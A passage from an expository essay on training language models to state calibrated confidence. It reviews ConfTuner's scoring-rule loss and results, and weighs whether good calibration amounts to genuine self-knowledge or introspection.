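Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid targets for whole types of question. Their method, also called ConfTuner, has the model answer a question and then looks at the probability *q*ᵢ that it gives to each possible confidence number *i* from 0 to 100. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

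loss = Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)²

The loss is the Brier penalty for each number, weighted by the model's probability of writing it. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "50". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.082. Training lowers the loss by moving probability towards the numbers with smaller penalties.

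Like the Brier score, this loss is a proper scoring rule, which means the model minimizes its expected loss by writing the whole percentage nearest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only a right or wrong mark for each answer, so nobody has to decide in advance what the confidence should be.

Li and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which typically require combining several facts. The table gives averages, calculated from the published scores, over four question sets the models hadn't trained on. These sets cover school maths, trivia, questions that need unstated reasoning steps and questions that invite misconceptions.

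| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.568 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.315 | 0.254 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

Lowering every stated confidence by the same amount could have produced the better ECE but not the better AUROC, so the models had become better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, even on new kinds of questions.

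Another of their experiments shows that this needn't come from self-knowledge. Li and colleagues trained Llama to state confidence in GPT-4o's answers, and compared its numbers with GPT-4o's own. Llama did better on both average ECE (0.097 against 0.164) and AUROC (0.628 against 0.595), though most of the difference in AUROC came from the questions with unstated reasoning steps. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal activity, so it must have relied on the questions, the answers and its own knowledge of the subjects.

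The comparison favours Llama because only Llama was trained for the task. To find out whether GPT-4o has useful information of its own, a tester would have to train it on its own answers too and see whether it then beat Llama. Kadavath and colleagues' test with two models had this design, and the advantage was small. This training probably both helps the model make better use of signals it already has and teaches it new clues about difficulty. The published results don't show how much each effect contributes.

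When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had mostly shifted its stated confidence among a few numbers it used often. Its confidence also didn't track difficulty well. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### What knowing what you know requires

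Kadavath and colleagues argue that if a model gives calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?", it must know something about what it knows. On this view, self-knowledge is an ability, and a respondent who can reliably say which questions they will get right has it. They can use any method, just as a person can know the way home by landmarks or by street names.

Research on animals uses a similar standard. Steyvers and Peters cite experiments in which rats waited longer for a food reward after some decisions than others. Researchers treat the waiting time as a report of confidence because it follows the same pattern as explicit confidence ratings from people and monkeys. If behaviour is enough evidence for rats, it is hard to say why models should have to meet a higher standard.

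People's confidence may not come from looking inward either. In the theory of Gigerenzer and colleagues, someone who picks the German city with a Bundesliga team as the larger of two is 91% confident because that cue is right 91% of the time. The 91% is a fact about German cities, and anyone who had learned it would give the same number. Requiring a model to ignore such facts would rule out a method people often use to judge their confidence.

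The case against treating a good score as self-knowledge starts with people like Ann and the stranger, who write the same numbers, although we wouldn't say that the stranger's numbers show what the stranger knows. Lin and colleagues make a related point about honesty, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without having that person's beliefs. Binder and colleagues don't count a model as introspecting when it correctly reports being bad at three-digit multiplication if it learned this from feedback on its mistakes, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the same feedback.

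Steyvers and Peters describe two more things that researchers think human metacognition requires. The first is privileged access to one's own thoughts, which distinguishes metacognition from judging what other people think. The second is a separate assessment of the thinking that led to an answer, which they suggest language models may not make unless prompted. They also cite evidence that models are worse than people at keeping their own beliefs apart from a speaker's when they interpret uncertain statements.

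A defender of the behavioural view can accept the example of Ann and add two behavioural tests. Ann's confidence would have to separate her right answers from her wrong ones among equally hard items, and change when her knowledge changed. The stranger would fail both tests. This version of the view is more convincing because it excludes respondents who judge only difficulty, without requiring agreement about what happens inside a mind. By this standard, the evidence for language models is positive but weak. Their predictions contain a little information about their own factual knowledge, but another model could make most of the same correct predictions.

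The difference matters when a model has an unusual gap in its knowledge. Suppose a true/false quiz has 1,000 items, and 50 of them are about a town that most models know well but this one has never read about. If the model judges only difficulty, it will state 90% confidence on those 50 items and get about 25 right by guessing, so it will be 40 points overconfident on them. If it is calibrated on the other 950 items, its overconfidence on the whole quiz will be only 2 points.
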